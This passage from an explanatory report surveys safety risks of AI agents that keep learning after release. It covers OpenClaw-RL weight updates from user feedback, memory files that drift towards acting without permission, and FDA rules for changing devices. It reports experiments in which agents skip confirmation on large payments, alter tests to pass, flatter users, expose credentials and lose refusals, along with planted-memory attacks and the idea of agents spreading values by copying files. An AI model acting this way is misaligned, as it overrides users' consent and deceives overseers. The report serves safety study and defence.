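Here $r$ is the judge's score, and $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. The function clip replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Training lowers the loss by making the token more likely when the score is +1 and less likely when the score is −1.

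The hint part has the same form, but replaces $r$ with a value based on the teacher. At each position, the revised version looks at the four tokens that the agent's model considered most likely. For each of these tokens, $v$, it computes

$$A_v = s_v \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v) - \log p_{\text{old}}(v),\, -1,\, 1\big)$$

and then adds up the four results. $s_v$ is the token's share of the probability that the old model gave to these four. If the judge has written several hints, the system uses the one for which the teacher's four likeliest tokens overlap most with the model's own.

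The clip in the second formula stops a single token from dominating the update. Suppose the agent's model assigns a 40 percent probability to starting a line in bold, and the teacher, given the hint "write more casually", assigns it 2 percent. The difference of the logarithms is −3.0, but the clip limits it to −1. In a test where the reward came from the outcome of a task, answers grew steadily longer without the clip. By the end, half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth with it.

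The clip on $\rho$ comes from PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. As Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, it keeps the new model close to the old one in each update. With the limits above, which are those listed for the project's general agents, raising a rewarded token's probability from 10 percent brings no further benefit past 12.8 percent. But the next update starts from the new probability, so after nine updates, or 144 samples, the token's probability could reach 92 percent.

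Both clips therefore limit the size of a single update, but not how far the model can move from the version its developer tested. A penalty for distance from the original model, like the one in the GPT-4o example, would limit that movement. In the March experiments, the strength of this penalty was zero for personal agents and 0.01 for general agents, which learn from terminals and other software.

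The score is also cruder than in most reinforcement learning. OpenClaw-RL adapts GRPO, which Cui and colleagues describe in its usual form. The model writes several answers to the same request, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A live user sees only one answer, so OpenClaw-RL uses the raw score instead. A satisfied user therefore strengthens every part of an answer, including parts that the user ignored or would have been happier without.

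### What the judge counts as success

In the revised version, the judge is instructed to score whether the answer fulfilled what the user intended. The score is +1 if the user says thanks or moves on to the next step, −1 if the user asks for a correction or repeats or rephrases the request, and 0 if the follow-up is unrelated. Under these instructions, a request for a change always counts as negative feedback.

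Like the rewards for Cursor's model, these rules suit programming better than tasks where the user can't judge the result. A user who doesn't notice a wrong figure will move on, which rewards the wrong figure. A command that deletes the wrong file also finishes without an error, and the instructions call for positive scores for successful tool results.

If a user rephrases a request after the agent refuses it, the same instructions treat that as a sign of failure, with no exception for requests the agent ought to refuse. If a user wrongly insists that the agent has made a mistake, a true answer would likewise receive a −1, and possibly a hint containing the false claim. The thumbs-down votes on GPT-4o could also discourage an honest answer, but they didn't supply the wording of a dishonest one. Wang and colleagues did not test how the instructions handle refusals or mistaken corrections,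 so both points are inferences from the wording.

### The homework experiments

In the March experiment, a language model played a student who used the agent for homework and did not want anyone to find out. The homework consisted of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. In a second setting, a simulated teacher used the agent to grade the homework and wanted specific, friendly comments.

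The language model that simulated the users also scored how well the agent's first answer to each problem matched the users' preferences. Before training, the average score was 0.17.

| What the model learned from | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Scores alone helped little in this experiment. Hints worked well but slowly, and combining the two was already effective after eight updates. A clear change in style appeared after 36 homework problems for the student and 24 graded assignments for the teacher. A person might make that many requests in a few days, which leaves little time to notice an unwanted change before the model has learned it.

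The revised version added a simulated teaching assistant, who wanted detailed and specific comments. The student finished the homework, the teaching assistant graded it, and then the teacher commented on its strengths and weaknesses. Training counted as successful once the agent's opening answer had satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. This took an average of 15.0 sessions when each user had a separate model, and 10.3 when all three shared one model and used it at the same time. Methods that stored notes about the user instead of changing the weights took about 15. Using a judge with 8 billion weights instead of 4 billion made little difference.

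For someone with their own model, retraining was therefore no faster than keeping notes, which a user can read and delete, unlike a change to the weights. Speed alone gave a single user no reason to accept the risks of changing the weights, but the measure does not show which method satisfies users better in the long run, or on tasks where notes would take up too much of the prompt.

### A satisfied user and everyone else

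The student's agent learned to write in a plain, casual paragraph instead of using bold type and numbered steps. In a published example about a girl saving for a jacket and shoes, the agent answered correctly both before and after training. Before training, it also noted that it had not yet changed any files, but after training it left this out. One example doesn't show a pattern, but such notes matter when an agent can edit a person's files, and a student who wants text that looks human has a reason to dislike them.

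The teacher was trying to assess what the student could do, and so had the opposite interest to the student's. The system learns only from the person talking to it, so it cannot take the teacher's interest into account, and by its measure an agent that became better at disguising its work was a success.

Before training, the teacher's agent wrote "Correct. Well done!", and afterwards it praised each step. One comment assured the student that they had clearly understood the problem, although in the March experiment the agent had written the homework. The agent also said that many students miss one of the steps, which it could not have learned from the assignment. The training rewarded friendly and specific comments, and the teacher got them, but they were less informative about the student than the original comment.

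The student behaves better in the revised version. Under the instructions in its appendix, the student is confused by the homework, wants to learn the method, and must not ask the agent to hide that it helped. The student still has to object to answers that are too polished or too formal, and the appendix still includes the jacket example from March. A relaxed, human-sounding explanation can serve a student who wants to understand or one who wants to cheat, so someone inspecting the trained agent's answers could not tell which kind of student had trained it.

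None of the simulated users could have taught the agent to be accurate. Under the revised instructions, the student cannot solve the problems, and the assistant and the teacher have not read the homework and must never mention a number, a step or an answer. Their replies could only be about style and level of detail, so none of them would have objected if the agent had begun to grade wrong answers as right.

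### One model for several people

With a shared model, each of the three users needed about a third fewer sessions than with a separate model, which suggests that training on one person's reactions improves the agent for the others too. More frequent updates may also have helped, since three people fill a batch of 16 samples faster than one.

This was an advantage here because the three users wanted compatible things, and comments can be both detailed and friendly. But if one member of a family kept telling the agent to skip its warnings, the others would probably get fewer warnings too, without having asked for this or knowing why. In Gboard, thousands of phones contribute to each training round, and clipping limits how much any one of them can change the model. With three users, each supplies about a third of the training data, and OpenClaw-RL doesn't limit one person's share.

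It is also unclear what would happen if users sharing a model disagreed. The model might follow whoever had used it most recently. It might also learn to tell users apart and give each one the responses that person rewards, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did when only a few of its users rewarded harmful advice. Sharing also raises a privacy problem, since a model can memorize what it trains on. The code page includes a request not to give the agent sensitive personal information, which is hard to follow when using a personal assistant.

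### Does the rest of the model stay intact?

The appendices to the two versions give the settings, prompts, example answers, comparison of judges and test of answer length, but nothing that measures whether the trained agent still refuses harmful requests, tells the truth or keeps its other skills. The only evaluation of a personal agent that scitix describes is the one with the student and the teacher. The project also reports gains for agents that use terminals, desktop software and programming tools, but those models learned from the results of their actions rather than from a user's tastes.

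The best evidence on forgetting comes from a closely related method. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with the judge and the hint. They show the model the user's next message and compare its probabilities for the old answer with and without that message:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid \text{request, next message})}{p(y_i \mid \text{request})}$$

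Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and each probability also depends on the tokens before it. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely and "yes" becomes more likely. If the user instead changes the subject, the values stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. This seems safer than a rule that rewards the agent whenever the user moves on.

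Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because the users' replies contained some kind of feedback. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in the ordinary way on ChatGPT's answers from the same conversations. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning |
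|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chat answers | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 18.9 |
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 73.2 |
| Hard mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 51.2 |

Learning from the next message caused almost no loss of ability, apart from a small drop in mathematics and coding for the smaller model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B scored 36.6 percent before training and 36.5 percent after. With randomly chosen conversations, its score for mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4, and its gains elsewhere were smaller.

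Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse on everything except creative writing, partly because it copied older chatbots' answers, many of which had dissatisfied the users. Even so, the comparison shows that the same conversations can improve or damage a model, depending on how it learns from them.

The researchers also tested personalization, again with simulated users. Qwen3-4B learned to write briefly, casually and for beginners. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 percent of the time after 200. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B learned three preferences in a row, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

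One of those three simulated users disliked empty praise such as "Good question." A model that learns from its user can therefore become less flattering in tone if the user wants that. But it is easier for a user to dislike compliments than to welcome disagreement, and none of the three asked to be told when they were wrong.

This is encouraging for OpenClaw-RL, which also learns from the next message, but it covers only part of the problem. The broad tests covered models trained on many people's conversations. For the personalized models, the results measure only how well answers matched the user's taste, and the judge was told to ignore whether the answers were correct. Kleine Buening and colleagues also report no test of refusals. They warn that users' replies may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method cannot by itself tell harmless feedback from an attempt to corrupt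 the model.

Refusals need to be tested separately because they can weaken while other skills remain intact, as the experiments with harmless training data showed. An agent that learns from its own answers might forget less than the models in those experiments, as *RL's Razor* suggests, but whether this protects refusals is unknown.

### Screening what the agent learns from

Feng, Qu and colleagues found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (November 2026) that chat models lose some of their resistance to harmful requests when they learn from users' queries. They also found that screening the queries beforehand reduces this loss.

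OpenClaw-RL could apply such a screen while samples wait on the server to form a batch of 16. A judge model has already evaluated each sample by then. The same model could check whether a sample would teach the agent to deceive someone or comply with a harmful request and, if so, drop it before training. The agent could still answer the user normally, so a mistaken rejection would lose only one training example.

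Such a screen would catch obvious cases more easily than gradual ones. No single request for a less formal tone looks harmful, and only the whole series of requests, together with the student's purpose, shows what the agent is learning to do. Filtering can also redirect bad behaviour instead of removing it, as it did with the booking agent that Williams and colleagues trained.

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt in which the model reads the user's reply. In OpenClaw-RL, the teacher could receive a rule such as "stay honest towards third parties" along with the hint, so a correction would change the agent's style without overriding the rule. They did not test the idea, and it relies on the model to apply the rule correctly while its weights are changing.

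Before loading each update, the server could also test the new weights on a fixed set of harmful requests, harmless requests and factual questions, and keep the old weights if the results got worse. A phone has little room for a second model to judge the answers, but this server already runs one. Testing would delay the update, but the agent could keep working with the old weights in the meantime. The test would have to include cases where the user's wishes conflict with someone else's interests, since an agent can pass a test of refusals and still help a student deceive a teacher.

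## Personal agents that rewrite their own memory files

OpenClaw can learn about its user without retraining. In its standard form, the agent keeps notes and instructions in plain text files on the user's computer. The software places these files ahead of the user's request at the start of each session, according to *ZoneClaw* (2026), a proposal for defending such files against attacks. Both the user and the agent can edit the files, and one edit can affect every later session. Keeping notes requires no training hardware, and in the OpenClaw-RL tests it satisfied a user about as quickly as retraining a separate model.

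### What 24 ordinary messages do to the files

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether everyday conversations lead OpenClaw to write harmful habits into its files. The researchers used 70 conversations with 24 user messages each, half in English and half in Chinese, none of which contained an attack. The conversations covered five kinds of help, such as scheduling and communication, and seven patterns, such as the user wanting fewer requests for confirmation or wanting the agent to carry on when a tool fails. For comparison, the researchers made four more versions of each conversation, each with one planted instruction, for example in a note that seemed to come from a website. They ran all 350 conversations three times on each of four models and restored the original files after every run.

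A program then compared the files before and after. It searched the added lines for combinations of words such as "confirm" and "no need". It gave each changed file a severity from 0 to 3 on three points: whether the new text weakened the need for permission ($a$), widened the use of tools ($t$) or let the agent act without checks ($u$). The file's score is the average of the three, multiplied by the file's importance, $w$:

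$$\text{score} = w \cdot \frac{a + t + u}{3}$$

| Files | Contents | $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md, AGENTS.md, TOOLS.md | Long-term memory, the agent's instructions, its habits for using tools | 3 |
| USER.md, IDENTITY.md, SOUL.md | User profile, the agent's identity, its style | 2 |
| HEARTBEAT.md, memory folder | Operational context, short-term notes | 1 |

A conversation's harm score is the sum of the scores of all the files changed in it. In one conversation, a user preparing a team meeting told the agent in the second message to take small actions without asking every time. In the eighth message, the user asked it to write down its new defaults, and the agent put them in MEMORY.md. By the end, it had added 69 lines to that file, including rules to act first and to use more of the user's history by default. The program gave the file a severity of 3 on all three points, so the file scored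 3 × (3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 9. A short note in the memory folder scored 0.

These are the average harm scores:

| Model | Ordinary conversation | Most harmful planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 |

The small difference between the columns is less alarming than it looks, because the versions with a planted instruction contain the whole ordinary conversation plus one line with much the same message, so similar scores are to be expected. GPT-5.4 drafted the ordinary conversations from a prompt that allowed the messages to drift gradually towards the habit in question, so they were not neutral either. When a user repeatedly asks an agent to stop checking and then asks it to write this down, the request can be expected to appear in the file. Xu and colleagues did not report scores for conversations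 without such requests.

The test with real conversations is more informative on this point. It used 50 harmless chats from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, each expanded to 24 messages. The harm scores were lower than for the invented conversations, but all four models still made some risky changes.

Seven doctoral students also judged 40 of the file changes. The program flagged 87 percent of the changes that most of the students considered risky, but it often rated minor changes too severely. The harm score is therefore a cautious warning about what is in the files, not a measure of what the agent does next.

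Xu and colleagues propose StateGuard, in which other language models inspect the added lines after each exchange and undo risky changes. With three models voting, the average harm score fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, at a cost of less than half a cent per run. The three models missed only 4 to 5 percent of the risky changes, but they undid 49 to 61 percent of the harmless ones, so the agent would forget much of what its user wanted it to remember. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user about doubtful changes instead. Users who had just asked for fewer questions would then get more, and many would probably approve every change.

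### From a clean-up to a payment

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tasks to track how notes that agents write in their own memory files affect later sessions. In one example, a user says during a clean-up, "go ahead, no need to check with me," and the agent writes a note not to ask for confirmation. In a later session, it handles a $1.2 million payment run and sends the money to an unverified account without checking.

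To measure how often this happens, the researchers had each model do 20 small programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time the agent asked for permission, the user objected, and the agent later wrote a note about it. The researchers then loaded these notes into new sessions with 200 high-stakes tasks, half in programming and half in everyday life. In each task, checking the files or accounts involved would have revealed a reason to ask the user first.

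Without memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without asking in less than 1 percent of cases. When they had their own notes, Sonnet did so in 79 percent of everyday tasks and 81 percent of programming tasks, and Opus did so in 58 and 49 percent, respectively. The notes also led both models to skip safety checks they could have run by themselves, although the user had complained only about interruptions.

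The problem often starts when the agent writes the note. Suppose acting without asking is right in one context, $c_0$, the clean-up, and harmful in all others. A careful note records both the action and the context, $(\text{act}, c_0)$, and a careless one records only the action. If the agent follows the careless note to the letter, the share of tasks in which it does harm rises from zero to

$$P(x \neq c_0)$$

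where $x$ is the context of the next task. If one task in five is a clean-up, that share is 80 percent.

Careful notes would not be enough, because agents also apply a memory more broadly than the user meant. Liang and colleagues gave some agents the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, so they could see what the user had been talking about. Sonnet and Opus still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of task.

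Other harmless requests had similar effects. Some users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. With notes from these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55 percent of comparisons, up from 21 percent. Training on users' votes made GPT-4o too agreeable, but here a few lines of text had a comparable effect. With notes from users who had suffered from uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 became too critical instead, reporting flaws in 60 percent of sound arguments, up from about 1 percent.

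In a third experiment, agents correctly updated outdated software tests and wrote notes on how they had done it. These notes led Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on 74 percent of later programming tasks, up from 29 percent, mostly by altering the tests. They barely changed how often the newer Claude Fable 5 cheated.

The researchers scripted the first conversations and chose later tasks in which the old note did not apply. The rates therefore show how strongly a note can influence an agent in the wrong situation, but provide little evidence of how often real users' agents encounter such situations.

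### True memories in unrelated tasks

An agent with many notes cannot put all of them in the prompt, so the software searches for the relevant ones. It usually turns the request and each note into a list of numbers and picks the notes with the highest cosine similarity to the request. This finds notes with similar subjects or wording, but it does not determine whether a note should influence the task.

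In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences with three memory systems and with OpenClaw. They looked for three problems: memories that affected an unrelated task, answers that wrongly agreed with the user's stored beliefs, and tool settings that became less safe. The figures are OpenClaw's failure rates in percent. The first problem cannot occur without memory.

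| Model | Unrelated tasks, memory | Agreement, no memory | Agreement, memory | Tool settings, no memory | Tool settings, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 30.5 | 88.0 | 31.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 18.0 | 51.0 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.0 | 25.0 | 33.5 | 48.6 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 28.6 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.5 | 20.0 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 82.9 |
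| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 | 22.9 | 77.1 |
| Average | 30.9 | 19.3 | 44.3 | 38.6 | 61.0 |

Memory made every model worse on both measures that have a baseline. The models differed widely, however, and GPT-5.1 seldom had the first two problems. The absolute rates also depend on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues took the first two tests from PersistBench, a benchmark that inserts memories straight into the prompt. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) cites median failure rates on that benchmark of 97.8 percent for agreement and 53 percent for unrelated tasks across 18 models.

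The tool test, from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), combines memories from a person's private life with 105 work tasks. In one case, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent chooses a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. In a test based on the programming service GitLab, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led a model to make a project public instead of private, which would have exposed code subject to health privacy law.

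Dabas and colleagues also tested whether any memory would have this effect. Memories of traits such as impatience or thrift made 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings worse, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories of the same length and style. Llama-3.3-70B apparently treated the trait memories as instructions rather than facts about the user. They shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way, and when the researchers pushed the activity back, the model chose the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

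This was a worst-case test in which a language model had rewritten the scenarios to make the settings drift as far as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's options. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85 percent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent in GPT-5.4.

Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories helps only partly, reducing the share of worsened settings from 50 to 33 percent for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues built MemGate, a network with 9 million weights that sits between the search and the prompt. For each request, it multiplies each number in a note's representation by a factor between 0 and 1 to weaken misleading similarities, then reranks the notes. With GPT-4o mini on OpenClaw, it cut failures on unrelated tasks from 27.0 to 3.5 percent, but unsafe tool settings fell only from 62.9 to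 54.3 percent and inappropriate agreement from 33.5 to 31.5 percent. MemGate also filters only what the search returns, so a rule in MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw loads at every start, would presumably bypass it.

A malicious user can also weaken refusals by planting misleading memories, such as a note about an invented project. Zhang and colleagues tested harmful requests that seemed legitimate when paired with a harmless-looking note about a hobby, role or project. On OpenClaw, the average attack success rate rose from 3.1 percent without memory to 19.9 percent with it, even though the weights were unchanged.

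### Text and weights as places to store learning

People can misjudge an agent's notes even after reading them. Liang and colleagues had a language model rate how far each of 599 notes went beyond the user's instruction. It rated 93 percent of them as too broad, but the ratings did not reliably predict which notes would lead to unsafe actions, so inspecting the text cannot replace testing the agent.

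Text also lets a user delete one lesson and keep the rest, whereas an adapter has no line that corresponds to a single lesson. But the agent may have written the same lesson several times. In the meeting example, it changed MEMORY.md after 13 of the 24 messages, and several of those changes concerned acting without asking. Restoring an earlier copy is more reliable, but it also removes the useful notes made since then.

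Memory files are easy to copy and edit and, unlike an adapter, also work with a different base model. But *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, points out that anyone who can change OpenClaw's files, for example through a malicious add-on, can permanently alter the agent's behaviour.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test an agent as its notes accumulate. They save copies of the memory at different lengths and run the same test requests on each, without letting the tests add to the memory. This separates the effect of a growing memory from changes in the user's work. When they instead counted an email assistant's mistakes over time, the count rose even for an assistant without memory, because the emails had become more sensitive.

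Researchers tested agents on OpenClaw with 20 routine programming tasks. In each task, the agent followed a note it had written earlier, which could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated work. Agents exposed credentials more often as the memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and agent software. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10 percent on OpenClaw and 30 percent on a similar program, SecLaw. The risky note stayed the same throughout, so a developer who tested each note separately would have missed the increase.

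Over months, an agent could collect far more text than 20,000 tokens, which is about 15,000 words. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers will struggle to imitate such a memory before release. They could generate enough text, but it would lack long chains of cause and effect. They could test agents at intervals after release, which would be expensive, or test them without memory and hope that the results carry over. Copies of users' real memories would be the most realistic test material, but they are private, so the tests would probably have to run on the user's own machine.

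### Bounded and legible updates

The essay distinguishes updates by two properties, both matters of degree. An update is bounded if there is a limit on how far it can take the agent from the version the developer tested. It is legible if people can read what the agent has learned. Most of the essay's concerns are about unbounded, opaque updates, typically changes to the weights.

People can read OpenClaw's text files, and the fixed weights limit what the notes can do, but only loosely. A short note took Sonnet 4.6 from almost never acting without permission to doing so in four out of five cases. OpenClaw-RL's changes are much harder to read and less limited, since it changes the weights and its March version applied no penalty for moving away from the original model.

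According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if agents that learn through text can do most office jobs. It expects open-source developers to do so anyway, which could pressure companies to follow. It also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that learning through text is enough for the hardest work. He thinks an agent that invented whole new fields of science would need to change its weights, because it could not work with centuries of new knowledge through its prompt alone. A later post in the same series, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, favours research that makes text-based learning more attractive and a model's trained character harder to override.

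### Three routes to changed values

The essay describes three ways in which an agent's values might change after release. The first is uncontrolled generalization. A developer can choose training data that encourage good behaviour, but after release an agent learns from whatever job it has. The essay compares such an agent to people who become more manipulative after years in sales, and cites the homework agent in OpenClaw-RL as an early case.

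This route has the most evidence. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the influence of the notes spread from harmless chores to dangerous actions, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar weakening of refusals from stored text alone. After a coding agent stored strategies from its earlier work, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45 percent, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

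The second route is reflection on goals. An agent might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless, decide that one matters more, and save this conclusion for later sessions. It might also replace many separate values with one simple principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. Without memory, such conclusions disappear when the chat ends. The essay argues that reflection will be useful to capable agents and that developers may encourage it, but it acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view of what triggers such changes. It supports this route with reasoning and examples from philosophy, and none of the memory experiments above tested it.

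The third is spread between copies. If many agents share a memory or a set of weight updates, what one writes can influence all the others. The essay discusses Alex Mallen's argument that values involving long-term influence would spread most, because an agent with such values has a motive to pass them on. Storing memory as text makes one version of this easier, since an agent whose learning is all in files could reproduce itself by copying them, without stealing any weights.

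The evidence here is indirect. The essay cites chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts that other people could use to recreate the personas. A direct channel already exists, since copies of Anthropic's programming agent that work on the same task can share an instruction file, but the essay gives no example of values spreading through such a file.

### Possible benefits

The essay also lists four ways continual learning could help alignment. One is automating AI safety research, which it does not explain further. Another is that readable memories would give monitoring software an overview of what an agent knows, in addition to its current reasoning and actions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a similar idea on office assistants. Before the agent answered, their monitor examined the memories that a search had returned. It caught 97 to 98 percent of the cases that would have led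 to a violation, but it also raised many false alarms.

Developers could also correct an agent soon after it misbehaves in a new situation, instead of waiting for the next model or adding another instruction to the prompt. However, according to the essay, methods that teach skills well may not teach values as well.

Finally, an agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better, provided that it is honest and recognizes that something has gone wrong. In the OpenClaw and SecLaw tests, the agents could see their own notes, but none pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

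## Medical devices and the EU AI Act: approving a model that will change

A safety test describes a model as it was when tested. If the model keeps learning, the result stops being valid, even if nobody has made a mistake. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why this is a problem for regulators and suggests some responses. The US rules for medical devices and the European Union's AI Act already have provisions for products that learn after approval.

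### How a test result expires

The essay uses an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code. It then learns from its users for six months, and three things could go wrong:

- Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them.
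- Users object when it refuses. Many have a legitimate purpose, so it learns that giving in usually pleases people.
- It learns to recognize the formal style of safety tests and behaves more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

These scenarios are hypothetical. The second is the most convincing, because harmless training data can weaken refusals and the judge in OpenClaw-RL treats a rephrased request as a sign that the previous response failed, even if that response was a refusal.

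Constant testing is not enough on its own, because a model that learns from every conversation would also learn from the tests, and might learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. A developer who controls the software can keep test conversations out of the training data, but an outside auditor posing as an ordinary user can't.

Other tools of regulation depend on a fixed model too. A version number no longer identifies one set of weights, and the published description of a model's abilities goes out of date. If the model causes harm, it is hard to tell whether the original training or the later learning was responsible. The essay suggests four responses:

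- Drift bounds would keep a model within a measurable distance of the tested version and trigger a new test if it moved too far.
- Update logs would record what the model learned, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour.
- Compartmentalization would separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn.
- Continuous certification would replace a single approval with monitoring, and regulators would see the model's behaviour in real time.

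According to the essay, none of the four is fully developed. Two of them also fit poorly with a model that learns on one person's phone, because a log of what it learned would contain private messages, and few people would want a regulator watching their assistant in real time. The essay predicts that learning during use is some way off for the most capable models. Cursor's five-hour update cycle suggests that it may arrive sooner, although Cursor tests each version before releasing it.

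### The FDA's plan for changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat patients. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. However, its application for the device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes certain future changes. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

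The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update.
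3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 and kept these three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) outlines the new version, which also covers when a change still needs a new application. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorized plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

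### How the manufacturer tests each change

The 2024 guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest version, with pass marks set in advance. Suppose a patient monitor originally detects 90 percent of emergencies, and the plan allows a new version to be at most 2 percentage points worse in each comparison. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could take the monitor from 90 to 80 percent without failing a test. When each version is also compared with the original, any version below 88 percent fails. OpenClaw-RL limits each update only relative to the previous weights, so it lacks this protection.

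The test data must stay separate from the training data, and the manufacturer should explain how it will avoid tuning the model to a test it reuses. The FDA also asks what prevents somebody from maliciously adding or deleting data, which amounts to data poisoning. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. If the version passes, the manufacturer updates the device's labelling, informs users and keeps monitoring the device.

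The guidance uses hypothetical devices to show what a plan covers. In one example, software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After the manufacturer retrains the model, false alarms fall and the software still detects emergencies about as well as before, so no new application is necessary.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't mention this improvement and has no method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorization before advertising it. A new application is also necessary if a skin-analysis tool for doctors becomes one for patients. Even a planned change can require a new application if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, for example by determining the correct answers in a different way.

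These rules suit a device with one job and a measurable error rate. They would suit a personal assistant much less well, because its owner wants it to learn things that nobody listed in advance. A developer could still write a plan that specifies what must not change, such as how often the assistant answers harmful requests or agrees with a false claim, and let everything else change. That would reverse the FDA's approach, which is to authorize particular changes rather than allow everything that isn't prohibited.

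### Automatic updates and devices that differ

The guidance covers "continuous learning", in which software changes the model without human review. The FDA is willing to consider plans for this, but it considers these devices more complex and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying. It suggests setting limits on what an automatic update may do. Manufacturers must also state in the plan how often updates will happen, from once a year or less to continuously.

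A plan can allow devices to differ, for example between hospitals or patients, but the manufacturer then has to explain which local conditions justify a different version. In the guidance's example, software that recommends ventilator settings learns from patients with a particular condition at particular sites. The manufacturer checks the retrained model against patient outcomes and harmful events, and installs it only at those sites.

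A hospital can use results from many patients to check whether a local version works, but a phone usually has one owner. That owner may produce too little data for a reliable test and may approve of the behaviour the test should catch, as happened with GPT-4o. Tests for a personal model would therefore have to come partly from sources other than its owner.

The guidance shows that the FDA is open to continuous learning, but it doesn't identify any authorized device that learns continuously in use. All its examples are hypothetical, and in each the manufacturer tests the changed device before releasing it.

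Another rule prevents gradual decline from one product to the next. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA cleared before those changes. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

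### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

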